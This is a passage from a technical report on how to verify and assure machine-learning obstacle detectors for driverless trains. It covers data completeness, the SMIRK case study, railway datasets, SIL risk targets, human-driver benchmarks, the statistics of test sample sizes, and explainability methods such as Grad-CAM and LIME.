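|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,681 |
| 1 | 15 | 240 |
| 2 | 90 | 34 |
| 3 | 270 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 405 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.1 |

The average is almost ten images per class, but in 918 of the 1,024 classes the expected number of images is below five, and by chance about 420 classes will have none. The supplier would need three million images to expect 30 in each of the rarest classes. Five more attributes of the same kind would raise the number of classes to more than a million.

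Critics of ODD-based design call this the state explosion problem, and *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) cites it as one reason to try a different kind of model on railways. Engineers can reduce the number of combinations somewhat by removing impossible ones and merging classes that look alike on camera. They can also record rare scenes deliberately instead of waiting for them.

They can also test pairs of values instead of full combinations. In the example, 16 well-chosen tests are enough to pair every value of each attribute with every value of every other attribute. These tests include a person lying down at night, a person lying down in snow, and snow at night, but they may not include a person lying down in snow at night. Any three of the attributes have 64 combinations of values, and 16 tests can cover at most a quarter of them. Pairwise testing therefore works well for faults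 that depend on two conditions but may miss those that need three.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a paper on aviation, distinguishes two properties that are often both called "coverage". Data are complete if they span the combinations in the ODD, and representative if they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. A set with ten images in each of the 1,024 classes would be complete but very unrepresentative, because the railway mostly runs in dry daylight. A supplier may need two test sets, a complete one to find weak spots and a representative one to estimate how often the detector will fail in service.

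Neither property is permanent. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that developers only ever have a sample of the real distribution, and that machine learning normally assumes this distribution stays fixed. An ageing camera alone can change the distribution.

Schäfer and Cichon tried micro-ODDs on a simulated shunting locomotive in the Munich North yard. They divided one movement between two tracks into four micro-ODDs, all in clear weather around midday. They used plain cubes with edges of up to 3 metres instead of a list of obstacles. They ran 56 tests of KaITrain, an open-source system that detected obstacles by grouping laser-scanner points, without a neural network.

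The 56 tests exposed several faults, which is a good result for so small a domain. KaITrain handled cubes smaller than 2 metres well but failed to recognise larger ones as objects. Its map had only 27 points for 1.5 km of track, so on curves the locomotive braked for cubes on the neighbouring track. With no obstacle present, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. Cubes suit a detector that only checks whether the space ahead is empty. They would reveal much less about a network trained to recognise people, which may respond quite differently to a cube and a person of the same size.

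### What AMLAS requires of the data

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety argument for a learned component. In one of its six stages, developers derive data requirements from the safety requirements, then produce three separate data sets: one for development, one for their own tests and one for final verification. The verification set must not influence the training.

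*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that detects pedestrians in a simulator. The paper lists 20 data requirements under the four properties that AMLAS requires.

| Property | What it means | Examples from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data belong to the ODD and match the vehicle's sensors | Images show a road from a vehicle, with the camera in the same position as on the car |
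| Completeness | The data cover the whole ODD | Pedestrians from 10 to 100 m away, from standing still to running at 15 km/h, some partly hidden |
| Balance | No important group or class has too few examples | Fair shares by gender and age; images with and without pedestrians |
| Accuracy | The labels are right | The box around a pedestrian contains all of the person and is at most 10% too large in any dimension |

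Borg and colleagues adapted an earlier set of requirements that had asked for a "sufficient" range of examples. They replaced "sufficient" with "complete" or "all" so that an assessor could check whether the requirements were met. This was feasible because their operational design domain (ODD) covered only a rural single-lane road with no other traffic, speeds of at most 70 km/h, clear daylight with the sun overhead, and no more than one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line.

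### SMIRK's results

Borg and colleagues ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. This produced about 185 gigabytes of data. They trained the network on three adults and reserved three other figures for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran the verification.

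The network alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK also has an anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike the training data.

| Measure on the verification data | Target | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

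With the anomaly detector, SMIRK met every target, but misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. Over all distances, the detector added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 involved the construction worker. The three adults in the development data wore casual or business clothes, so the worker probably differed too much from that data. A similar failure would matter on a railway, where track workers are among the people most likely to be in front of a train.

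Detection was also worse in some other cases than the overall scores suggest. The network alone missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed the child in 24% of the images of children more than 80 metres away. These misses did not count against it because Borg and colleagues had placed that distance outside the ODD.

Tests of the complete SMIRK braking system used 25 of 2,430 possible combinations, chosen to cover every pair of parameter values. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

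All this took a two-year project with several companies, and the safety case comprises 34 pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues stress how large it became for such a minimal domain. They also point out a weakness in their data that a larger budget would not necessarily fix. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody puts it there, so the images without pedestrians hardly vary, whereas a real roadside is full of posts, bushes and bins that a network might mistake for people. They had to add cylinders to the training images before the network could tell pedestrians from simple shapes, and they consider how to specify such negative examples an open question.

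### Public railway data and their labels

Railway developers have far fewer public images to work with than road developers. The table draws on the comparison in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), and on *OSDaR-AR* (2026) and *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Contents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images from 530 videos, seen from the driver's position | One ordinary camera; no laser scanner or radar |
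| OSDaR23 | Colour and infrared cameras, laser scanner and radar; 20 object classes | Few sequences of more than ten frames with a moving train |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 frames with 33,556 boxes around people | Recorded at one test centre, in Görlitz |
| RAW-PED | 22,302 images labelled for people | Labels for people only |
| ESRORAD | Camera and laser-scanner data with people, road vehicles and bicycles | Recorded from a car; few railway scenes |

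In the worked example, 10,000 images left about 420 classes empty, even assuming that every image showed an independent scene with a person in it. RailSem19's 8,500 images come from 530 videos, so many of them share the same weather, light and track. RailGoerl24 has plenty of people, but a network trained on it could learn the look of its one site as well as that of a person. A supplier can use these datasets to start development, but they are much too small and uneven to replace the specification of an open line.

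Recording more data is difficult because the most important scenes, such as a person lying on a busy main line in fog, are dangerous to stage. Car makers have a milder version of this problem. An interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that the ODD drives data collection but that some of the required data remain very hard to get.

Label errors make the available images less useful. If 1% of RailGoerl24's boxes were wrong (about 336 boxes), a test on the dataset could not establish that a detector misses only one person in a thousand. Missing labels are worse. If a labeller overlooks a person 300 metres away who is only a few pixels wide, training on that image pushes the detector towards reporting "no obstacle". If the image is in the test set, a detector that misses the person is scored as correct, and one that finds the person is given a false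 alarm. SMIRK's labels came straight from the simulator, but they still led to a scoring problem. In one image, a single visible pixel below a pedestrian's arm probably made the correct box much larger, so a reasonable detection counted as false.

### Synthetic images

Simulation can fill the empty classes cheaply, with exact labels and no danger to anyone, but a network may not respond to a rendered person as it does to a real one. A supplier can check this by training two networks of the same type, one on real images and one on synthetic images, and testing both on the same real images. The difference in their miss rates measures the gap between synthetic and real data for that type of network on that rail line.

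For the synthetic half of this comparison, Guo and Rambach (2025), in *SynRailObs*, trained networks on synthetic images of people, animals, vehicles, rocks and random shapes on railway tracks. They tested the networks in real railway environments, on track with and without ballast and in various weather, and report consistent performance across distances and conditions. This is encouraging because the test scenes were real, but a supplier cannot tell from this consistency how many more people such a network would miss than one trained on real images.

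*OSDaR-AR* gives a less favorable account of fully simulated scenes. It reports that earlier synthetic railway datasets had realistic graphics but could not completely replace real data because of the gap between simulated and real images. Other researchers have cut objects out of ordinary photographs and pasted them into railway images. *OSDaR-AR* instead uses augmented reality to place virtual objects in real railway recordings, so the track, vegetation and camera noise are real and only the obstacle is artificial.

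That leaves a smaller gap to measure, but the obstacle, which is still synthetic, is the part of the image that matters most. A supplier that fills R-42.17 with virtual people would still need some real images of a person lying on a track, perhaps from a closed test site, to check that the miss rates for real and virtual people agree. If they agree in classes that have both kinds of image, the supplier has some reason to trust the synthetic results in neighbouring classes. It has much less reason to trust them for snow at night if all the real images were taken on a dry afternoon.

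## How rarely the system may miss an obstacle, and what testing can show

Suppose a supplier tests its detector on people lying on the track and finds that it misses 0.8% of them. Someone still has to decide whether 0.8% is low enough. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 402/2013, the common safety method, sets the procedure for deciding this when a change to the railway is significant. Braband, Kinas and colleagues, who worked on the German research project ATO-RISK, count removing the driver from a main-line train as such a change (in Oetting and Milius, eds., 2023, *Tagungsband Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*).

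### Three ways to accept a risk

For each hazard, the railway can choose among three arguments.

| Argument | What the railway has to show | What it yields for obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | A recognised rule already controls the hazard | SIL 1 for people on the track as a train enters a platform; no rule for detecting people on the open line |
| Similar reference system | The new system is as safe as an existing, accepted one | Little from metros; the human driver is a possible reference but hard to measure |
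| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated risk is tolerable | SIL 1 to SIL 3, depending on the function; in one project, a 1% chance of missing an obstacle |

A railway does not have to analyse a risk any further if it follows a code of practice that is generally recognised in the railway sector, relevant to the hazard and available to the assessment body. Braband, Kinas and colleagues identified VDV 399 as such a code for part of the task. This German specification for driverless operation at stations is the basis for Nuremberg's driverless metro, which opened in 2008. Its requirements amount to SIL 1, and its test object is a ball 30 cm across. The researchers accept it for main-line trains entering a platform slowly, because their speeds and brakes are similar to a metro's. A train that passes the platform at full speed needs its own risk analysis.

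Laws can also serve as codes of practice, which affects whom the target covers. German law forbids unauthorised people to enter the railway. Braband, Kinas and colleagues treat that ban as sufficient control of the risk to trespassers and people attempting suicide, although they still want the system to detect such people as well as it can. The risk to children, people with impaired sight or mobility, and anyone who has slipped down an embankment requires an explicit analysis.

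This distinction reduces the number of encounters in the risk calculation, which can make the target less strict. The network's task is no easier, though, because a camera cannot tell a trespasser from someone who has lost their way.

### From accidents to a target

For explicit risk estimation, ATO-RISK used a partly numerical method from a German pre-standard, DIN VDE V 0831-103, because Germany lacks the data for a fully numerical one. Analysts first assign a failure to an accident class described by typical events, assuming a severe but credible outcome instead of an average one. They then consider what else might prevent the accident and read off a tolerable failure rate, which converts to a SIL. Thomas and Conrad report that the results for selected driving functions range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The tolerable rate falls by a factor of 1,000 from the weak end of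 SIL 1 to the strict end of SIL 3.

How rarely the system may miss an obstacle depends heavily on what else might prevent the accident. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) covers the module that drives the train and leaves perception to separate work. Its analysts could count on automatic train protection, which stops the train from speeding whatever the driving module does. The designers had assumed that basic integrity would be enough for the driving module, but the analysts could not confirm this even with the existing protections. An obstacle detector has fewer protections behind it, because on most open track no other equipment would detect a person lying in front of the train.

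The safe.trAIn project chose a different kind of target. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Schlussbericht Safe.trAIn*, the final report of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The project therefore set a limit on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the detector misses an obstacle that is actually there. Its safety experts derived a limit of 1% using event trees, which start from an encounter and multiply the probabilities of what may follow. The detector's recall, the machine-learning term for the share of real obstacles it finds, must therefore be at least 99%, or 990 of every 1,000 people on the track.

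Meller and colleagues equate 1% with SIL 2, in agreement with ATO-RISK. The match depends on how often trains meet obstacles:

dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of failure on demand

A train that runs 5,000 hours a year and meets one obstacle in that time has 0.0002 encounters per hour. If its perception system misses 1% of obstacles, the system fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. At the same miss rate, the system would reach the SIL 2 band only if the train met fewer than one obstacle per 10,000 hours.

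The number of encounters depends on what counts as an obstacle. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) covers a regional network that recorded 921 accidents in 25 months. The network runs about 700 trips a day, and the paper assumes that each lasts 1.5 hours, which gives one accident per 870 train hours. Many of the accidents involved wild animals, which would usually endanger the train less than a car would. If all 921 accidents counted, a detector with a 1% miss rate would exceed even the SIL 1 limit.

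safe.trAIn's own detector was not ready for either standard of proof. The assessors Röhrig and Walter (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, judged its detection performance in tests too poor for the intended use.

### The driver as a benchmark

If a human driver is acceptable today, a detector that performs at least as well should be acceptable too, but the driver's performance is hard to measure. Braband, Kinas and colleagues estimated how often an average driver fails to react properly to a clearly recognisable obstacle on the open track.

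They used two methods to estimate how often a human driver errs. Hinzen's 1993 thesis, long the usual source in Germany, gives an error probability of 0.2% for a stressed driver in good conditions. They halved this to 0.1% because Hinzen deliberately overstated human error. Overstating it is cautious when the driver backs up a machine, but it sets a lenient standard for a machine that replaces the driver. The British method RARA, which also covers drivers' perception, gives 0.29% to 0.86% after allowing for shift work, the short time to react and the lack of anyone to check the driver.

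The methods disagree much more when the driver cannot immediately tell whether an object matters. In that case, RARA gives error probabilities of up to 100%, and Hinzen's figures differ from RARA's by up to a factor of 100. A supplier could therefore justify a strict target or almost none, depending on which method it uses and how clearly visible it assumes the obstacle to be.

Thomas and Conrad cite a simple assumption of 10⁻³ human errors per hour, which they say would lead to comparatively strict targets. The unit is probably a mistake, because a rate of one error per 1,000 hours is 100 times the limit for SIL 1 and would hardly constrain a detector. ATO-RISK counts errors per action, and one error in 1,000 actions does give a strict target because drivers seldom have to react to an obstacle.

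Lahneche and colleagues instead asked how many collisions drivers prevent. Railways record collisions but rarely near misses, so nobody knows how many obstacles drivers stop for. They therefore assumed that a driver can never stop in time at night or in a curve, so that every obstacle there causes a recorded accident and the accident rate equals the rate at which obstacles occur. If obstacles are equally common in daylight on straight track, any reduction in the accident rate there must be due to drivers stopping in time.

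They could place 611 of the 921 accidents by time and location.

| Conditions | Share of train running | Share of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight and straight track | 41.55% | 33.72% |
| Night, curve or both | 58.45% | 66.28% |

The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then:

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) ÷ (66.28 / 58.45) = 28.4%

Uncertainty in the accident shares gives a range of 15.7% to 39.8%. The figure for all conditions is only 11.8% because the method assumes that drivers avoid nothing in poor visibility.

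Errors in the assumptions could make this result too low or too high. If drivers avoid 10% of collisions at night and in curves, the figure for good visibility rises to about 36%. Lahneche and colleagues also used a 10-kilometre radius as the threshold for a curve. Over 400 metres, such a curve departs from a straight line by only 2 metres, so a driver may see well along it. However, if wild animals are on the track more often at night, the method overstates how many collisions drivers avoid by day, because some of those collisions would never have happened. The data also include stones thrown at trains, which drivers cannot avoid by braking.

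The figures of 0.1% and 72% measure different things. ATO-RISK's figure is the chance that a driver reacts wrongly to a plainly visible obstacle. Lahneche and colleagues measure whether the train stops before reaching the obstacle, which also depends on sight lines, speed and brakes. A driver could react correctly to 999 obstacles out of 1,000 and still hit most of them. The table shows how much the choice of figure changes the target for a train that meets one obstacle in 5,000 hours.

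| Benchmark | Failures per encounter | Failures per hour | Equivalent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver error, Hinzen's figure halved | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Driver error, RARA | 0.29–0.86% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 or SIL 1 |
| safe.trAIn target | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Collisions not avoided, good visibility | 72% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Basic integrity |
| Collisions not avoided, all conditions | 88% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Basic integrity |

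The last two rows are evidence against expecting a driverless train to avoid every collision, but they do not justify a detector that misses most people. Even late emergency braking lowers the speed of impact, and a train whose detector never sees the person will not brake at all. Lahneche and colleagues, four of whom work at the driverless-train company Futurail, call for detection at least as good as a driver's, at longer range and with high integrity. A fair comparison would test the driver and the detector on the same obstacles at the same distances.

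The benchmark also changes with the type of journey. *AutomatedTrain* (Knitter, Hey and colleagues, 2025) describes runs to and from stabling tracks, where today's driver proceeds on sight and must be able to stop before an obstacle. Trains move slowly on those runs, but a detector has to match a driver who should avoid nearly every collision.

Public expectations may be stricter than any of these figures. A presentation by safe.trAIn (2025) summarises the German operating rule as requiring the driver to prevent harm from the train, and suggests that the public will probably expect the same of a driverless train. Thomas and Conrad see a possible way forward in DIN SPEC 91516, which a German working group was working on in 2025. It is meant to describe human driving performance so that engineers can specify AI for automated trains.

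### How many tests a target needs

Suppose a detector misses each person with probability p, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that p is below some limit, the supplier needs enough encounters that a detector at the limit would be unlikely to pass by luck. If it accepts a chance α of being fooled, it needs:

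(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1% and α of 5%, n must be at least 298.1, so the supplier needs 299 encounters without a miss. Engineers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would pass only about 5% of such tests.

Good detectors can also fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of people has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. A detector needs a miss rate of about 0.035% to have a 90% chance of passing, which is almost 30 times lower than the limit the test is meant to verify.

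If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running t hours without one is e^(−λt). To show with confidence 1 − α that the rate is no higher than λ, the supplier needs at least −ln(α)/λ hours without a dangerous failure. At 95% confidence, this is about 3/λ hours. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one train running continuously. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need six years.

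Each failure raises the requirement.

| Failures during the test | Encounters needed for 1% | Hours needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 30 million |
| 1 | 473 | 47 million |
| 2 | 628 | 63 million |

If a detector misses one of 299 people in a test, the supplier can claim only that the miss rate is below about 1.6%. It cannot then extend the test to 473 people and claim 95% confidence as if it had planned that from the start. If such an extension were allowed, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time. The supplier has to fix the stopping rule before the test starts.

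Butler and Finelli used this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to argue that testing cannot feasibly confirm the very low failure rates required of such software. Aircraft software may have to meet limits near 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which would take three billion hours to demonstrate. They argued that running several differently designed programs side by side does not avoid the problem. The benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and showing that they are independent enough takes just as much testing.

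Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by considering how well past success predicts future success. Suppose an assessor begins with no preference among possible failure rates, and the system then runs for T hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance of 1,000 more. A failure-free record therefore supports predictions over a period of about its own length, unless the assessor has other strong evidence.

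Under these limits, a supplier can still test a 1% target by staging 299 encounters, but cannot directly test the stricter hourly rates before a train enters service.

### Sixty frames of one person

In 2026, Profile.ru reported on a Russian laser-based obstacle detector for driverless metro trains. The detector checks for departures from a mathematical model of a normal tunnel, and uses machine learning only to refine the decision in disputed cases. It found a person on the track 55.5 metres away in 58 of 60 frames, which the article describes as practically 100%.

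Two misses in 60 is a miss rate of 3.3%. Even if the frames were independent, the detector's true miss rate could be as high as one person in ten, at 95% confidence.

Frames of the same person are not independent. The article gives a single distance, which suggests a single scene. At ten frames per second, a common rate for laser scanners, 60 frames last six seconds. The person wears the same clothes in every frame, stands in much the same place and reflects the laser in much the same way. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

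effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. With 60 frames from one encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about two, and it falls to one if the frames always give the same result. A single successful encounter rules out only miss rates above 95%.

The rate per frame also does not directly measure whether the system meets the safety target. A train gets many frames as it approaches someone, so missing two of them may not matter if the detector finds the person in the next. But if the person's coat causes the misses, the detector may fail in every frame until it is too late to stop. A supplier with a limit of 1% per encounter should therefore count an encounter as a success only if the detector responds early enough for the train to brake, rather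 than rely only on recall measured over single images.

The team also reduced false emergency stops from 10.3 to 1.8 per kilometre of track, but a train would still stop every 560 metres on average, which is too often to run a service. Developers can usually reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it then misses more obstacles. A miss rate therefore means little unless the supplier also reports the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

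### When conditions or software change

The calculations also assume that the test encounters resemble those in service. Suppose a supplier stages 299 encounters with people standing on a test track in daylight, and the detector finds every person. If one in ten real encounters involves someone lying down at night, and the detector misses half of those, its miss rate in service is at least 5%. More daylight tests would tighten the bound on the daylight miss rate but would not reveal this problem. Röhrig and Walter report that safe.trAIn's safety evidence relied heavily on tests, and that tests of complex systems such as AI can be representative only to a limited extent.

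If a supplier tests each class of conditions separately, showing a miss rate below 1% in each of 1,024 classes takes 299 encounters per class, or about 306,000 in all, even if the detector never misses an obstacle. Testing only the overall miss rate takes far fewer encounters, provided that the supplier knows how common each class is. But the detector could pass that test and still have a high miss rate in a rare class, such as track workers in the rain.

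The software must also stay the same. When engineers retrain a network to fix one miss, it may start to miss people it detected before, so the earlier successes no longer count in full. The same can happen without retraining if the railway fits a new camera or the surroundings change.

If a supplier tests enough versions of a network, one may pass by chance. Suppose the supplier trains 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and tests each on 299 new encounters. There is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. If the supplier reports only that version, the result will look sound to the assessor. To prevent this, the supplier can record every attempt and reserve a final set of encounters for testing a single version.

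### Using the network's structure to choose tests

All these tests treat the network as a black box. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes a grey-box method, which also uses information about the network's inner workings. The method applies to convolutional networks, a common type for classifying images, and the paper's running example is obstacle detection for driverless freight trains.

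Peleska and colleagues first analyse mathematically how the trained network transforms an image from layer to layer. The analysis divides all possible input images into classification clusters and equivalence classes. Testers then run statistical tests based on these classes to estimate the remaining probability of a dangerous misclassification, with an upper confidence limit. They argue that nobody can justify a claim of thorough test coverage without such a link to the network's structure.

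For example, the earlier toy network compares a patch of track with the ballast around it. Its two units divide the images into a "lighter" class and a "darker" class, and the network applies one simple formula within each. A tester whose images show only people in pale coats can see that none of them fall in the "darker" class.

The formula for failure-free tests also gives the number of random images needed to include rare classes. A tester needs 2,995 images for a 95% chance of including at least one from a class that makes up 0.1% of scenes. Including the class does not show that the network handles it well.

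A network's output can be correct for some images in a class and wrong for others. The faulty version of the toy network outputs "clear" for the whole "darker" class, which is right for damp track but wrong for a person in a dark coat. Testers therefore need to test several images from each class or divide the classes more finely, which quickly becomes unmanageable in a large network.

The method also depends on the same sampling assumptions as black-box testing. Analysis of the network can reveal a class of images that nobody has tested, but not how often such images occur on a particular line. Retraining changes the classes, so testers have to repeat the analysis. Peleska and colleagues calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for slow freight trains. That rate is for a system with several redundant channels, which they assume fail independently, not for a single tested network.

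### Simulation and shadow running

Meller and colleagues say safe.trAIn used a virtual test field, a simulation of the train's surroundings, because staging hundreds of encounters on a working railway is expensive and disruptive. The project aimed to show how a safety case could work in principle, not to complete one, but it still needed test data. Röhrig (2025) reports in the full *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* that missing test data delayed the work and contributed to a three-month extension.

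A simulator can run 2,995 encounters overnight. If the detector finds every simulated person, the supplier can claim a miss rate below 0.1% in simulation. To extend the claim to the railway, it also has to limit how often the detector finds a simulated person but misses the real one in the same situation:

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of "found in simulation, missed in reality"

The supplier can estimate the last term by staging real encounters and reproducing each one in the simulator. If 299 pairs include no such disagreement, that term is below 1% at 95% confidence, and the limit for the real miss rate is about 1.1%. This takes as many real encounters as the supplier would have needed without the simulator, so simulation is a poor substitute for real trials when the aim is to establish a rate. It is much better for finding faults, because when the detector misses a person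 in simulation, engineers have a specific case to investigate on the track.

In shadow running, the detector runs on ordinary trains and its output is recorded, but it is not connected to the brakes and the driver stays in charge. This tests the detector in the line's actual weather, with vegetation and people in their natural proportions. It is also a good way to measure false alarms, since every request to brake on clear track is easy to find in the records.

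Misses are harder to count, because a detector that overlooks someone records nothing unusual. The supplier needs another source for what was there, such as the driver's braking, accident reports, a different sensor or people who review the video. If that source also tends to miss people in dark clothing at night, the test will undercount how often the detector misses them.

Dangerous encounters are also rare. If a train meets one every 5,000 hours, 299 encounters take about 1.5 million train hours, or three years for a fleet of 100 trains. Setting the target per encounter instead of per hour reduces testing only if the supplier stages the encounters. Profile.ru reports that a driverless train on Moscow's Big Circle metro line has covered more than 10,000 kilometres in tests without passengers, which is about 250 hours at an assumed average of 40 km/h. Even with no dangerous failures, those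 hours would support only a limit of about one dangerous failure per 83 hours.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Assessors usually have some opinion of a detector before they see test results, perhaps because they have seen how carefully the supplier developed it or how an earlier version performed. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with the test results, but the answer can depend heavily on details of the belief that nobody can justify. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In this method, the assessor states only a small part of the prior belief, and the calculation assumes the least favourable version of the rest.

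Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that there is a probability θ that the detector's miss rate is at or below ε, say 0.1%. The claim to support is that the miss rate is no higher than p, here 1%. The least favourable possibility is that a good detector is only just good enough, at ε, while a bad one is only just above p and so likely to pass many tests. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the claim is true is at least:

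θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows how many encounters without a miss are enough to bring this probability to 95%.

| Prior probability that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Even an assessor who starts at 50% needs more than the 299 encounters of the ordinary calculation. The ordinary calculation limits how often a bad detector would pass, whereas the assessor's gives the probability that this particular detector is good. If most detectors that suppliers submit are bad, one that passes 299 encounters may still have more than the 5% chance of being bad that the 95% figure suggests.

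In the least favourable case, a single miss reduces the probability that the claim is true to zero, because the prior belief allows a good detector to have a miss rate of zero, and such a detector could not have produced the miss. The assessor can avoid this by also stating a lowest believable miss rate, as Zhao and colleagues did when they applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

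The starting figure is hard to defend for a neural network. An assessor of conventional software can base it on decades of experience with established development methods. But Röhrig found no general package of measures for machine learning that corresponds to a given SIL, so each supplier has to show how effective its own measures are. Without that evidence, an assessor has little reason to start at 90% and accept 83 encounters instead of 569.

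## Explaining what a vision network responds to

A detector can pass 299 staged encounters by responding to the wrong feature. If everyone on the test track wears an orange safety vest, a detector that recognises people and one that recognises orange cloth get the same score, but the second will miss a child in a grey coat. Boucault and colleagues therefore ask how a supplier could show that the output depends on the right features of the input.

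Most methods for explaining a network's answers are post-hoc, meaning that engineers apply them to a finished network to estimate which parts or features of an image affected its answer. The alternative is to build the network so that people can follow how it reaches an answer.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it affected a chosen output, usually the score for "person". The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

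For the image of the pale coat, the correct and faulty versions of the toy network that compares a patch of track with the ballast both have a gradient of 1 for the patch and −1 for the ballast. The fault appears only in the heat map for the dark coat, where the faulty network's gradients are both zero. But an engineer who has that image can already see that the detector missed the person. Heat maps therefore depend on the choice of test images as much as ordinary tests do.

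*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that produces coarser maps specific to one answer. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" marks only the cat. The method uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, each a small grid of numbers recording where the image contains a particular feature.

weight of a feature map = average gradient of the score over that map

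heat at a position = the larger of 0 and the sum of (weight × value at that position) over all feature maps

Suppose an image shows a track worker on the left, the track in the middle and a signal mast on the right. The network has three feature maps with six positions each. One responds to orange cloth, one to upright edges and one to rails. The person score is a weighted sum of all the values, with weights of 0.5 for the cloth map, 0.1 for the edge map and −0.2 for the rail map.

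| Position | Orange cloth | Upright edges | Rails | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's torso | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Worker's legs | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distant track | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Near track | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top of mast | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Foot of mast | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The weighted sums add up to a person score of 2.2. If the network reports a person whenever the score exceeds 1, it finds this worker. The map has one bright spot, on the worker's torso, so an assessor could easily conclude that the network recognises people. Without the orange cloth, the score falls to 0.2 and the network misses the worker. The map correctly marks where the evidence is, but that spot contains both a person and a vest. Nobody labels the feature maps of a real network, so the assessor would not have the column headings that show here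 that the score depends mostly on orange cloth.

Real maps are also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues worked with grids of 14 by 14 positions. If such a grid were stretched over an image 1,920 pixels wide, each position would be 137 pixels wide, about 70 times the width of a person 990 metres away. Engineers can crop the image around the detection first, but this removes most of the surroundings, which may contain the misleading cue.

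### LIME and SHAP

Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, can work without access to the network's internal values. They hide parts of the image and record how the network's score changes.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the network's score from which patches are visible, giving most weight to the images closest to the original. LIME outputs a short list of patches, each with a positive or negative contribution to the score. Explaining one answer from a large image network took about ten minutes at the time.

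LIME works only if the cause of the network's output lies in particular patches. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain. If a detector misses a person because the whole scene is dim, LIME likewise has no patch to single out.

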